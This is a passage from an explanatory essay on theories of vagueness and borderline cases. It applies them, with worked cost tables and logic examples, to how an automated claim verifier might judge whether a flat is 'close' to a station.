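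A verdict should include the measurement where there is room, just as "about two-thirds full" is a better answer than "sort of". Where there isn't room, the choice of labels matters a good deal. Égré quotes the mathematician Émile Borel, who wrote in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". In the line-up experiment, where the form had no suitable label, 16 of the 76 students marked both "He is tall" and "He is not tall" as false. A verifier that used "false" this way would reject both "The flat is close" and "The flat is not close", and a renter who saw only the first verdict would cross the flat off the list.

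In the study by Serchuk and colleagues, 73% of the students called "Susan is definitely rich" false, but only 20% said the same of "Susan is rich". Readers therefore seem to hear a difference between the two. If a verifier has to reject something, it can reject the stronger claim that the flat is definitely close without telling readers that it is too far away.

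## Can a verifier put a probability on a borderline claim, and can that probability be tested?

The label "borderline" applies to both a flat 620 metres from the station and one at 780 metres, although the first is a much better candidate for "close". A verifier could express this difference by giving a numerical credence that each flat is close.

Epistemicists can treat such a number as a degree of confidence that the claim is true. If "close" has a cut-off, a flat 650 metres away is close exactly when the cut-off is at least 650 metres. We don't know where the cut-off is, but we can be more confident of some places than of others, as with a lost key. The ordinary rules of probability then apply. The credence that the flat is close and the credence that it isn't must add up to 1, because exactly one of the two claims is true. Lassiter (2009) describes the calculation as taking every exact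 language that people might be speaking and adding up the probabilities of those in which the word applies.

### From a credence to a verdict

Suppose the verifier spreads all its credence evenly over cut-offs between 600 and 800 metres. Its credence that a flat d metres away is close is then (800 − d)/200, which gives 0.75 for the flat at 650 metres and 0.9 for one at 620 metres.

To reach a verdict, the verifier also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 10 units and withholding a verdict costs 2. The expected cost of accepting a claim is 10 times the credence that it is false, and the expected cost of rejecting it is 10 times the credence that it is true:

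| Distance | Credence in "close" | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of withholding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 m | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | accept |
| 650 m | 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2 | withhold |
| 700 m | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | withhold |
| 780 m | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | reject |

So the verifier withholds a verdict at 650 metres and accepts the claim at 620, although neither claim counts as knowledge by the stricter margin-for-error standard. With these penalties, it should accept the claim for any flat nearer than 640 metres, where its credence is above 0.8, and reject it for any flat beyond 760. If the penalty for withholding were above 5, the verifier should never withhold, because the expected penalty for giving the verdict more likely to be correct is never above 5.

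A verifier that works this way cannot guarantee soundness. If it accepts ten claims with a credence of 0.9 in each, and the claims use unrelated vague words, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35.

The even spread is also hard to justify. Nothing we know about English suggests that the cut-off is as likely to be near 600 metres as near 700. Suppose instead that the verifier's probability rises steadily to a peak at 700 metres, the middle of the range, and then falls steadily. Its credence in the claim about the flat at 650 metres is then 0.875, so it should accept the claim instead of withholding. The verdict therefore depends on the spread, and the verifier needs a reason to prefer one spread to another.

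A mistake about the word may not matter to a decision. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, discusses someone who is choosing a basketball player and thinks taller is better. The choice depends on beliefs about height, and we don't need a credence in "He is tall" to explain it. Similarly, a renter who dislikes walking can decide from the 650 metres. A credence in "close" matters more if something depends on the word itself, such as a fine for letting agents who call a flat close when it isn't.

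### Ambivalence instead of uncertainty

Critics of epistemicism object that our attitude to a borderline claim isn't uncertainty. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, argues that epistemicists blur the distinction between questions we can't answer and questions that have no factual answer. Physicists may think there are facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody could ever learn. Field finds it incredible that whether a moderately wealthy person is rich could be anything like that.

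Field proposes that we regard a claim as indeterminate to the extent that our credences in the claim and its negation add up to less than 1. Suppose we haven't measured how far away a flat is, and we give a probability of 0.3 to its being clearly close, 0.5 to its being clearly not close and 0.2 to its being borderline. On Field's account, our credence that it is close should be 0.3 and our credence that it isn't should be 0.5. The missing 0.2 measures how far we regard the question as indeterminate. If we then measure the distance and become certain that the flat is borderline, both credences fall to 0. But our credence that the flat is either close or not close stays at 1, so Field can keep classical logic.

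These credences are hard to use in calculating expected loss. If the verifier is certain that a flat is borderline, its credence that "The flat is close" is false is 0, which suggests that accepting the claim carries no expected loss. Its credence that the claim is true is also 0, which suggests an expected loss of the full 10. It needs a further rule to choose between these figures. If it cautiously uses the higher one, it will withhold a verdict on every flat it is certain is borderline, whether the distance is 620 metres or 780. Field could answer that we are seldom certain that a flat at 620 metres is borderline. If we think it 60% likely to be clearly close, our credence that it is close is 0.6, which restores some of the difference between the two flats.

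Stephen Schiffer allows intermediate credences in borderline claims but thinks they belong to a different kind of attitude, vague partial belief. Someone with a vague partial belief is pulled both ways rather than unsure, and the attitude follows different rules from ordinary credence. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* illustrates the difference with two coins. If we toss two fair coins, our credence that the first lands heads and the second lands tails should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Now suppose the first coin is borderline shiny, the second is borderline old, and we half-believe each claim. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old, but an epistemicist who treats the two claims as independent has to give the conjunction a credence of 0.25.

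The difference grows with the number of claims. If a housing report makes ten independent borderline claims and an epistemicist has a credence of 0.5 in each, their credence that the whole report is true is about one in a thousand. Schiffer's rule gives a conjunction the lowest of the individual values, so the whole report still gets 0.5. His answer is less obviously the natural one here, because most people would probably expect a report with ten doubtful claims to contain a mistake.

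MacFarlane finds the idea of a second kind of partial belief promising but shows that Schiffer's rules have strange results. We can adapt one of the examples to two flats, at 700 and 720 metres. Suppose our partial belief is 0.5 that the nearer flat is close and 0.4 that the further one is. By Schiffer's rules, our partial belief that both are close should be 0.4, but so should our partial belief that the further flat is close and the nearer one isn't, which is impossible if only distance matters. An epistemicist gives the first claim 0.4 and the second 0. MacFarlane also works through a case in which Schiffer's rules for combining the two kinds of belief give values that add up to 0.97, when Schiffer's own basic law requires 1.

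### Guessing the last close metre

Some philosophers think we can't even guess where a cut-off is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry, Nicholas Smith denies that anyone can guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Field denies that anyone rational can fear having only now crossed the line into old age. We don't need evidence to guess or fear something, but we do need to understand it. If we can't guess or fear that a cut-off is in a particular place, perhaps we can know there isn't one just from understanding the word.

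This is easier to believe when nothing depends on the cut-off. A letting agent who faces a fine could well hope that 650 metres counts as close, though the agent may really be hoping for a lenient tribunal.

The entry also gives an epistemicist's reply, which uses bets. Suppose you are certain, for each metre from 600 to 799, that it is not the last close one. For each metre, you should then be happy to take a penny for a promise to pay £100 if that metre is the last. The 200 promises earn you £2. But if one of these metres is the last, you owe £100, and the bookmaker can claim it without identifying which promise you lost. To avoid a certain loss, you have to give at least some of the metres a small probability. If you treat them all alike, each gets 0.005, and a fair price for each promise is 50 pence.

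The argument assumes that there is a last close metre. Supervaluationists and Field grant this, since it follows in classical logic from the clear cases. Field's ideal believer could be certain that one of the 200 metres is the last while giving each a credence of 0, which is the combination the bookmaker exploits. But Field denies that accepting classical logic for a claim commits us to ordinary probabilities for it. As Keefe reports, Smith thinks it is irrational to bet on a borderline claim at all, because nobody will ever settle the bet. The argument works against people who are willing to bet on where "close" stops, but it doesn't show that anyone should be.

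### What 0.75 means to a supervaluationist

A supervaluationist can also assign 0.75 to the claim that the flat at 650 metres is close. If the admissible cut-offs run evenly from 600 to 800 metres, the flat is close on three quarters of the precisifications. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, discusses a version of supervaluationism on which the claim is "determinate" to degree 0.75. This number isn't the chance that the claim is true. Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, holds that such a claim is neither true nor false, and that the proportion isn't a degree of truth.

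If there are infinitely many precisifications, it is also unclear how to count them. Spacing the cut-offs evenly by distance gives 0.75, while spacing them evenly by the area of the circle each one marks around the station gives 0.78. Williams is agnostic about whether there is a privileged way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of precisifications.

Even if people agreed on the proportion, that would not settle what to believe. Williams contrasts matching our credence to the proportion with Field's recommendation of having no credence in either the claim or its negation. Keefe expects no uniform answer and thinks people may reasonably lack belief in one borderline claim, half-believe another and feel unsure about a third.

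The proportion also can't replace the epistemicist's credence in calculating the expected penalty. If accepting a claim that isn't true counts as a wrong verdict, then accepting a borderline claim always incurs the penalty of 10, and the verifier should withhold at 620 metres as well as at 650. If only accepting a false claim counts, accepting either claim incurs no penalty. Either way, the difference between 0.75 and 0.9 doesn't affect what the verifier should do.

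Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, describes a third position, which keeps bivalence but denies that vagueness is ignorance. One interpretation of "close" is correct, but it is indeterminate which. Suppose one map puts a flat 300 metres away, which is clearly close, and an equally reliable map puts it 700 metres away, which is borderline. An epistemicist whose credence that a flat at 700 metres is close is 0.5 should average the two cases and have a credence of 0.75 that this flat is close. On the third position, our credence should be 1 if the correct cut-off is at least 700 metres and 0.5 if it is lower. It is therefore indeterminate whether the right credence is 1 or 0.5, but it is definitely not 0.75.

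On this view, withholding can be definitely wrong. Williams holds that an action is definitely wrong if, on every precisification, some alternative beats it, even if it isn't the same alternative each time. At 650 metres, accepting carries no penalty if the cut-off is at least 650, and rejecting carries none if it is lower. Withholding carries a penalty of 2 in both cases, so it is definitely wrong. We don't reason like this under ordinary uncertainty. In an example Williams gives, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. If we block the shaft they are in, we save them all, and if we block the other, they all drown. If we do nothing, one drowns. Doing nothing is never the best choice given where the miners are, but it is the sensible choice when we don't know where they are.

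It seems wrong for a verifier to be bolder about a borderline claim than about a claim whose evidence is missing. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014), an agent may reasonably choose differently on different occasions, because there is no recipe for weighing the possibilities. A verifier built on this model could accept a claim today and reject it tomorrow, unless it kept a record of its earlier choices and stuck to them. An epistemicist has a much simpler justification for withholding a verdict.

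### A forecast with no outcome

The epistemicist's advantage depends on having the right probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them. We can check a weather forecaster by looking at the days they gave a 75% chance of rain. If it rained on about three quarters of those days, their forecasts are well calibrated. We can't do this for claims that a flat is close, because nobody finds out whether the flat at 650 metres was close.

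The lack of an outcome also makes it harder to say what the number means. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani describes Bruno de Finetti's proposal to measure a credence by the price at which somebody would either buy or sell a bet. This works for a coin toss because the coin eventually lands, but nobody could settle a bet on "The flat is close". Mahtani adds that even for an ordinary question, such as whether a neighbour has a tin of sardines, we would have no reason to name 0.352 instead of 0.353, and suggests that the word "credence" is itself vague. A program can store exactly 0.75, but that precision comes from the spread somebody gave it.

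Even if an omniscient being told us which flats are close to the station, we could not test the verifier's calibration on flats alone. Suppose the verifier gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that a flat is close, for each of 100 flats 650 metres from the station. Since "close" has one cut-off for all of them, either every flat is close or none is, so the success rate would be 100% or 0%, not 75%. To test calibration, we would have to use claims with many unrelated vague words and know the hidden cut-off for each word.

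Keefe imagines two people, Bob and Cam, who both know a man's height but differ slightly in how strongly they believe that he is tall. This is an objection to Smith's theory, which says that when we know the other facts, our credence in a borderline claim equals its degree of truth. On that theory, Bob and Cam would have the same credence. If epistemicism is correct, one of them may be more accurate. The same is true of our two verifiers, which gave the flat at 650 metres credences of 0.75 and 0.875. We can measure each verifier's error by squaring the difference between its credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the cut-off is 700 metres, the errors are about 0.06 and 0.02, so the second verifier is better. If it is 640 metres, they are about 0.56 and 0.77, so the first is better. We can't tell which verifier is better because we can't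 tell whether the cut-off is above or below 650 metres.

We can still test whether the verifier's credences are consistent with each other. Its credence that a flat is close should never rise as the distance increases, and its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Both of our verifiers pass these tests, so the tests don't help us choose between them.

We can also test the probability that a randomly chosen speaker would call a flat "close", by asking enough people. But this isn't the probability that the flat is close, because a survey doesn't show how use fixes the word's meaning. A verifier that reported 0.55 for a flat at 690 metres could be well calibrated about what people say, whether or not the flat was close.

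### What an accuracy score measures

Reported accuracy scores hide the same difficulty. Suppose human annotators give yes-or-no labels to a test set of 100 claims, 80 clear and 20 borderline. A verifier is right about all the clear claims and agrees with the annotators on 13 of the borderline ones, so its reported accuracy is 93%.

For an epistemicist, the 20 borderline claims have correct labels, but nobody knows them. The verifier may be right about anywhere from none to all of them, so we can know only that its accuracy is between 80% and 100%. The reported 93% measures agreement with the annotators, who could not know the correct labels either. For a gap theorist, the 20 claims have no correct labels. We can leave them out and report an accuracy of 100%, or count each definite verdict on them as a mistake and report 80%, but neither method gives 93%.

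The epistemicist's range for the verifier's accuracy can narrow slightly if some of the claims are related. If the verifier accepts a flat at 700 metres and rejects one at 680, at least one verdict must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 99%. If it accepts the flat at 680 metres and rejects the one at 700, at least one verdict must be right, so its accuracy is at least 81%.

Borderline labels can also reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose that a second verifier gets 77 of the clear claims right and agrees with the annotators on 18 of the borderline ones. It scores 95% and beats the first verifier, although it made three identifiable mistakes and the first made none.

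Something similar happened when Seo and colleagues cleaned up their collection of fact-checking examples. They removed the ambiguous examples, corrected 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the collection) and ranked nine verifiers again. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for the task, fell from second place to fifth, and three larger models each moved up a place. Less than four points had separated those four verifiers before the cleanup. The models are now old, but testing better ones would not correct a wrong label.

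The study doesn't show how much of the change came from ambiguity, because the researchers compared rankings only before and after making both repairs. On the ambiguous examples alone, with the original labels, MiniCheck scored highest, at 30.9, and OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4. The researchers had looked for ambiguous examples only where at least one of four other language models disagreed with the label, so models that reason like those four were likely to score badly. The scores therefore aren't good evidence that MiniCheck handles ambiguity better.

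Most of these examples were also not borderline in the philosophers' sense. The largest group, about 38%, depended on incomplete or indirect information in the document. Another 20% depended on background knowledge, such as whether the reader knew that H₂O is water, and 10% on how exactly a number had to match. Most of the rest involved language, a category that includes ambiguous as well as vague wording.

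### Finding the vague claims among the disputed ones

Disagreement between annotators is therefore a poor sign of vagueness by itself. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to divide it up. They ask several raters whether a rule permits a given case, and estimate for each rater the probability x of a "yes". If m is the average of these probabilities and v is their variance, the disagreement score is

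4m(1 − m) = (average of 4x(1 − x)) + 4v.

The first part measures how undecided each rater is, and the second measures how far the raters differ. If two raters are both completely undecided (x = 0.5), the score is 1 and comes entirely from the first part. If one is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the score is also 1 but comes entirely from the second part.

We could use the same formula for claims about flats, but neither part measures vagueness alone. Two raters may both be undecided because they haven't seen the distance, or firmly disagree because they take "close" in different senses. A borderline flat can also leave raters undecided or lead them to disagree.

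A better method is to remove the other causes and ask the raters again. Dong and colleagues describe work by Chen and Zhang in which more context made raters less uncertain and discussion reduced their disagreement. For the flat, we can supply the distance, state that "close" means close on foot, and check the label for slips. If careful raters still hesitate or disagree, vagueness is the most likely explanation. Discussion is less useful here, because raters who talk until they agree may just have adopted a common cut-off.

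Labels from a language model may not contain any disagreement to examine. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that models can force borderline cases into a definite category, which hides that the cases are borderline, and that their outputs can end up as the "ground truth" in benchmark datasets. Suppose one model labels the 20 borderline claims in our test set, and somebody trains a second model on similar labels. The second model could match all 20 labels and score 100%, but for an epistemicist its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

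## Is a hidden truth value more useful to a verifier than no truth value?

Epistemicists and gap theorists disagree about how accurate a verifier is, but they may not want it to return different verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts a claim only if it knows the claim is true, and rejects one only if it knows the claim is false. Suppose also that, on the epistemicist's view, the cut-off for "close" is 700 metres, though slightly different usage could easily have put it anywhere from 600 to 800. The supervaluationist treats the cut-offs in that same range as the precisifications of "close".

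### One claim at a time

For the epistemicist, it is true that the flat at 650 metres is close, but the verifier can't know this, so it withholds a verdict. For the supervaluationist, the claim is neither true nor false, so the verifier can't know that it is either, and again it withholds a verdict. On both views, the verifier accepts the claim for flats up to 600 metres away and rejects it for flats beyond 800. A renter couldn't tell from the verdicts which theory the verifier's designer believed.

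The two views differ over completeness. For each of the 200 flats at 601, 602 and so on up to 800 metres, there are two claims, "It is close" and "It is not close". According to epistemicism, exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the verifier misses 200 truths, as would any verifier that accepts only what it knows. According to supervaluationism, none of the 400 claims is true, so the verifier misses nothing. By this count, a hidden truth value leaves the verifier worse off than a gap does. But the count is better under supervaluationism only because fewer claims count as true, and the theory doesn't help the verifier find any truths.

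A hidden truth value could matter more to a verifier that has to guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry contrasts W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe beyond the evidence, with William James, who allowed it when a choice is forced and momentous. If the verifier must answer "true" or "false" at 650 metres, an epistemicist thinks one answer is right, though nobody could ever find out which, while a gap theorist thinks both are wrong.

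### The line between "true" and "neither"

MacFarlane argues that dropping bivalence does not get rid of hidden boundaries. If there are truth-value gaps, some flat is the last one for which "It is close" is true, and one metre further out the claim is neither true nor false. Nobody can say where that boundary is either. A theory with degrees of truth also has a hidden boundary, at the last flat to which "close" applies to degree 1. Both theories must explain why we can't find these boundaries, and once we have that explanation, MacFarlane thinks, we might as well accept bivalence. Adding more categories between true and false adds more boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", which he made about theories with infinitely many degrees.

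For a verifier, this means that "neither true nor false" is also a verdict it can't always be sure of. Suppose that the claim is true up to 600 metres and false beyond 800, but that slightly different usage could have moved each limit by up to 20 metres:

| Distance of the flat | Status of "The flat is close" | Can the verifier know the status? |
|---|---|---|
| up to 580 m | true | yes |
| over 580 m, up to 600 m | true | no |
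| over 600 m, up to 620 m | neither | no |
| over 620 m, up to 780 m | neither | yes |
| over 780 m, up to 800 m | neither | no |
| over 800 m, up to 820 m | false | no |
| beyond 820 m | false | yes |

The gap theorist's verifier now misses truths as well. It can't accept "It is close" for the flats from 581 to 600 metres, or "It is not close" for those from 801 to 820. It misses 40 truths, compared with 200 for the epistemicist's verifier, so the gap theory still does better on completeness, but the difference is now only one of degree.

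Supervaluationists can answer that "admissible precisification" is itself vague, so nothing settles exactly where the true claims stop. Then there is no hidden fact at 600 metres, but the verifier still can't certify that the claim there is neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Wright goes further and thinks there are no definite borderline cases, while Raffman thinks calling something borderline is never compulsory. She supports this with evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. But a pupil who recognised no borderline cases of "noonish" would not have learned what "-ish" means. This seems right about cases in the middle of the borderline range, but it doesn't settle which cases near the edges are borderline.

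MacFarlane prefers to treat a borderline verdict as a decision. He notices that we talk about an apple's size in different ways. If we are comparing the apple with a baseball whose size we can only judge roughly by eye, it is natural to say "It might be as large as that baseball". If we have measured the apple and are wondering whether to call it large, "It might be large" sounds odd, and "We could count it as large" is better. Epistemicism doesn't obviously explain this difference, since on that view both questions have answers that we don't know.

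On MacFarlane's account, accepting a vague claim can commit us to ruling out certain combinations of facts and standards for the word, without committing us to a particular fact or standard. Suppose a verifier has accepted that a flat at 650 metres is close, and a report then says that another flat, somewhere between 640 and 660 metres away, is close too. Accepting the second claim rules out only combinations such as a distance of 655 metres with a standard of 650. It leaves open whether the flat is within 650 metres and whether the standard is looser than that. If somebody later measures the flat at 655 metres, the verifier can keep the claim by loosening the standard. Such a verifier would need a record of its past decisions more than a theory of truth values.

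### From "close" to "definitely close"

A verifier may also have to check arguments, and here epistemicism seems to have a clear advantage. If every statement is true or false, all the classical rules of inference work. Supervaluationists accept every logical truth of classical logic, but whether they can keep its rules of inference depends on how they define validity. For them, truth is truth on every precisification, so the natural definition, as Incurvati and Schlöder note, is global: an argument is valid if, whenever its premises are true on every precisification, so is its conclusion.

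By this definition, "The flat is close, so it is definitely close" is valid, because being true on every precisification is what "definitely" means to a supervaluationist. Here are the relevant statements for the flat at 650 metres, on two of the precisifications and overall:

| Statement | Cut-off 640 m | Cut-off 700 m | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat is close | false | true | neither |
| The flat is definitely close | false | false | false |
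| If the flat is close, it is definitely close | true | false | neither |
| The flat is not definitely close | true | true | true |
| The flat is not close | true | false | neither |

Four familiar rules now give bad results:

- **Conditional proof** lets us assume P, derive Q and conclude "If P, then Q". Here it gives "If the flat is close, it is definitely close", which is not true.
- **Contraposition** turns "P, so Q" into "Not Q, so not P". Here it takes us from "The flat is not definitely close", which is true, to "The flat is not close", which isn't.
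- **Reductio** lets us reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction. We know that the flat is not definitely close. If we assume that it is close, it follows that it is definitely close, which is a contradiction. So we conclude that it is not close, and again we have gone from a truth to something that isn't true.
- **Argument by cases** starts from "Either the flat is close or it is not". In the first case it is definitely close, and in the second it is definitely not close. So it is one or the other, and there are no borderline cases.

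Fine used the step from P to "definitely P" to show how conditional proof fails. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, shows that the rules still aren't safe if "definitely" is itself vague. Some philosophers had concluded that they were, because the step may then no longer be valid. But "The flat is close but not definitely close" can never be true on every admissible precisification, because the first half requires the flat to be close on all of them and the second half requires it not to be close on at least one. The statement therefore leads to a contradiction, and reductio would again let us conclude that if the flat is close, it is definitely close.

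### Arguments that never mention "definitely"

Few housing reports use the word "definitely" in this sense. Cobreros (2011) points out in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* that, without this word, exactly the same arguments are valid in supervaluationism as in classical logic. Keefe defended supervaluationism on the ground that classical rules of inference fail only where "definitely" or a similar device occurs.

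Delia Graff Fara found cases without any such device. She used a looser standard of good reasoning, on which we may rely on shared background knowledge as well as logic, as we do in "It's red, so it's coloured". Her example concerns tall people, but it works equally well for flats:

1. Flat A is close.
2. Flat B is not close.
3. So flat B is more than a metre further out than flat A.

If both premises are true on every precisification, A is within 600 metres and B is beyond 800, so the conclusion must be true. By supervaluationist standards this is a good argument. Contraposition lets us swap line 2 with line 3 and negate both:

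1. Flat A is close.
2. Flat B is at most a metre further out than flat A.
3. So flat B is close.

This is the tolerance principle again, and by repeating the argument we can reach a flat five kilometres away. A supervaluationist has to accept the first argument and refuse to contrapose it. Williamson observes that people don't avoid the paradox this way. Hardly anyone finds the first argument convincing, but the step from it to the second seems harmless.

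Williamson finds similar failures elsewhere. A report might describe two rents as "about equal". Suppose this means they differ by less than some amount, which usage leaves open between £10 and £20. It cannot be true on every precisification that rents x and y are about equal, that y and z are about equal, and that x and z are not, because the first two conditions mean that x and z differ by less than £20, and the third means that they differ by at least £20. Reductio would let us conclude that if x is about equal to y, and y to z, then x is about equal to z. But £500 and £507 are about equal on every precisification, and so are £507 and £514, while £500 and £514 are not about equal on the strictest one. A few hundred such steps would make £500 about equal to £5,000.

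Supervaluationists can also run into trouble when they give something a temporary name. They accept that there is a last close flat, and in ordinary reasoning we could then say "Call it flat N" and see what follows. But no flat is the last close one on every precisification, so whichever flat we call N, "Flat N is close and the next one is not" can't be true. That sentence therefore leads to a contradiction, and by the usual rule for such names, "There is a last close flat" would too.

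Williamson gets his oddest result by treating an ambiguous word in the same way. "Close" can mean near or airless. If a flat is close on both readings, it is near and airless. If it is close on neither reading, it is neither near nor airless. In each case it is near if and only if it is airless, so argument by cases would prove, without any evidence, that nearness and airlessness always go together. Keefe rejects the comparison between vagueness and ambiguity, so she need not accept this treatment of ambiguous words. But a checker that left "close" ambiguous would have to avoid the same mistake.

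### Judging an argument on each precisification

One response is to weaken the rules. Keefe suggests that if we derive Q from P, we should conclude only "If definitely P, then Q". Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin restrict the steps we may take after making an assumption. Williams, as Williamson reports, judges the derivation by one standard of validity and the resulting conditional by another. Williamson objects that such repairs make unreasonable demands on people who are trying to reason. A program could meet these demands if every step in the argument were labeled with the rule it used, but machine-written prose doesn't usually have such labels.

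Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes seven definitions of validity that a supervaluationist could adopt, and recommends a local one. On this definition, an argument is valid if, on each precisification, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "The flat is close, so it is definitely close" then fails, since with a cut-off of 700 metres a flat at 650 is close but not definitely close. Graff Fara's first argument also fails, because on the same cut-off a flat at 700 metres is close and one at 701 is not, although the second is only a metre further out. All four rules are safe because every precisification obeys classical logic.

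Williamson and Keefe object that this local definition doesn't fit supervaluationism. If truth is truth on every precisification, they think, validity should preserve that, not truth on each precisification separately. Varzi replies that we often want to reason from premises that have no definite truth value. We may not know exactly what "small" covers, but we know that if one person is small and another is shorter, the second is small too. This is a good reply, and the local definition also preserves truth in the supervaluationist's sense, because if the premises of a locally valid argument are true on every precisification, so is its conclusion. A checker that uses this definition loses only inferences like the one from "close" to "definitely close".

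Once supervaluationists accept the local definition, epistemicism loses most of its advantage. Litland and Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Vagueness & Modality*, recommend the same logic to epistemicists and local supervaluationists. The two sides interpret "definitely" differently but follow the same rules for using it, though Magidor's doubts about Distribution would require epistemicists to change theirs. A program could use this logic to check arguments whichever theory was right.

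If supervaluationists insist on the global definition, the loss of reductio would probably matter most to a checker of machine-written arguments. Arguments about "definitely" are rare, so losing contraposition for them would hardly matter. But people often argue by assuming the opposite of what they want to prove, and so do the language models that learned from them. The small certificate in Philipp's system began this way ("If x were false..."), but it contained no vague words, so each step could rely on the lines before it. When an argument about "close" or "about equal" ends with "so the assumption was wrong", a global supervaluationist can't accept the last step on its form alone. The checker would have to make sure that no step since the assumption was like Graff Fara's first argument.

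An epistemicist's verifier that accepts only what it knows should not automatically move from accepting P to accepting "definitely P". Because the KK principle fails, it may know that a flat is close without being able to know that the flat is definitely close.

### How a sorites passes a checker

A checker that uses classical rules can still be misled by a sorites argument. Suppose a machine-written argument starts from the claim that a flat 100 metres away is close and concludes, in 4,900 steps, that a flat five kilometres away is close too. Each step applies modus ponens, which epistemicists and supervaluationists both accept, to a premise of the form "If a flat at n metres is close, so is one at n + 1". A proof checker would correctly certify that the conclusion follows from the premises. If another program then accepts every premise in which the one-metre difference seems too small to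 matter, it will accept all 4,900, and the flat at five kilometres will count as close.

An epistemicist holds that exactly one of the premises is false. A random sample of 100 would include it only about 2% of the time, and even then an inspector would not recognise it. A supervaluationist holds that none of the premises is false, but that the 201 premises from n = 600 to n = 800 are neither true nor false. A random sample of 100 would contain about four of these. That would help an inspector who could tell that they were not true, but most people find them as convincing as the rest.

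A verifier that accepts only premises it knows will stop the argument at the same place on both theories. The first premise it can't accept is the one for n = 600. For an epistemicist, this is because the cut-off could easily have been 600 metres, and for a supervaluationist, it is because 600 is one of the admissible cut-offs. In both cases the verifier accepts that the flat at 600 metres is close but doesn't conclude that the next one is.

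Tolerance steps are harder to notice when they don't come in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Sainsbury's advice that anyone who wants to defend a sorites argument should present the premises in an apparently random order, so that no two neighbouring cases appear together. A long housing report could do this by accident, saying on one page that a flat is "hardly further out" than another close one and making a similar comparison between two other flats ten pages later. A reader is unlikely to put such comparisons together, but a program could sort them by distance and find that they form a chain.

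### Precisifications as votes

Suppose that we treat the precisifications as members of a panel and ask how to combine their verdicts. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, do this with judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups such as courts can reach joint judgments on connected questions. In their paper, dated 20 November 2026, they consider five conditions on a rule for combining the verdicts:

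1. The rule gives a result whatever the precisifications say, as long as each one is classical.
2. Whatever follows logically from true statements is true.
3. If the precisifications agree about everything, the result is what they agree on.
4. Whether a statement is true overall depends only on the precisifications' verdicts on that statement.
5. Every precisification makes a difference to the result in some situation.

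List and colleagues show that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five conditions. If we also require every statement to be either true or false, no rule meets all five. If we then give up the fifth condition, the only rules left are what they call dictatorships, in which one precisification is correct and the others don't count. They take this to capture the structure of epistemicism. The conditions don't determine which precisification is correct, as an epistemicist would expect.

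A majority vote fails because it can contradict itself. Suppose that there are three precisifications of "close" and "cheap", and that they give these verdicts on one flat:

| | The flat is close | The flat is cheap | The flat is close and cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisification 1 | true | true | true |
| Precisification 2 | true | false | false |
| Precisification 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority vote | true | true | false |
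| Only precisification 1 counts | true | true | true |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |

A verifier that settled claims by majority vote among three programs could make the same mistake. It could accept that the flat is close and that it is cheap, but reject the claim that it is both.

The proof about dictatorships starts by calling a group of precisifications decisive if any statement true on exactly those precisifications is true overall. If two groups are decisive, so is their overlap. Suppose P is true on exactly the first group and Q on exactly the second. Then P and Q are both true overall, so "P and Q" is true overall, though it is true only on the overlap. If every statement must be true or false, then whenever we divide the precisifications into two groups, one of them is decisive. So we can keep dividing the decisive group until only one precisification is left.

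The result doesn't quite apply to "close" on its own, because the first condition is too strong for it. No flat can be close with a cut-off of 600 metres and not close with a cut-off of 700. List and colleagues note that if the precisifications line up in this way, a majority vote is consistent and, unless there is a tie, gives every statement a truth value. But the boundary is still sharp. With cut-offs of 600, 650 and 700 metres, the majority vote always matches the middle one, so "close" stops at 650 metres.

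If we give up the fourth condition, we can use other rules. We could decide simple claims such as "The flat is close" by vote and work out the rest by logic, which would make the flat in the table both close and cheap. Every simple claim would still be true or false, so each word would still have its boundary. Or we could let simple claims be neither true nor false when the precisifications disagree, and calculate a longer claim's status from that of its parts. This would be easy to program, but "Either the flat is close or it is not" would then be neither true nor false for a borderline flat.

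The theorem about dictatorships also assumes that there are finitely many precisifications. If distance varies continuously, there may be infinitely many, and then other rules can give every statement a truth value without making one precisification correct. Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist but can't construct one. Even under these rules, bivalence would give "close" a sharp boundary for the flats. At each distance, either the precisifications on which a flat there is close are decisive or the others are, and moving the flat nearer only adds to the precisifications on which it is close.

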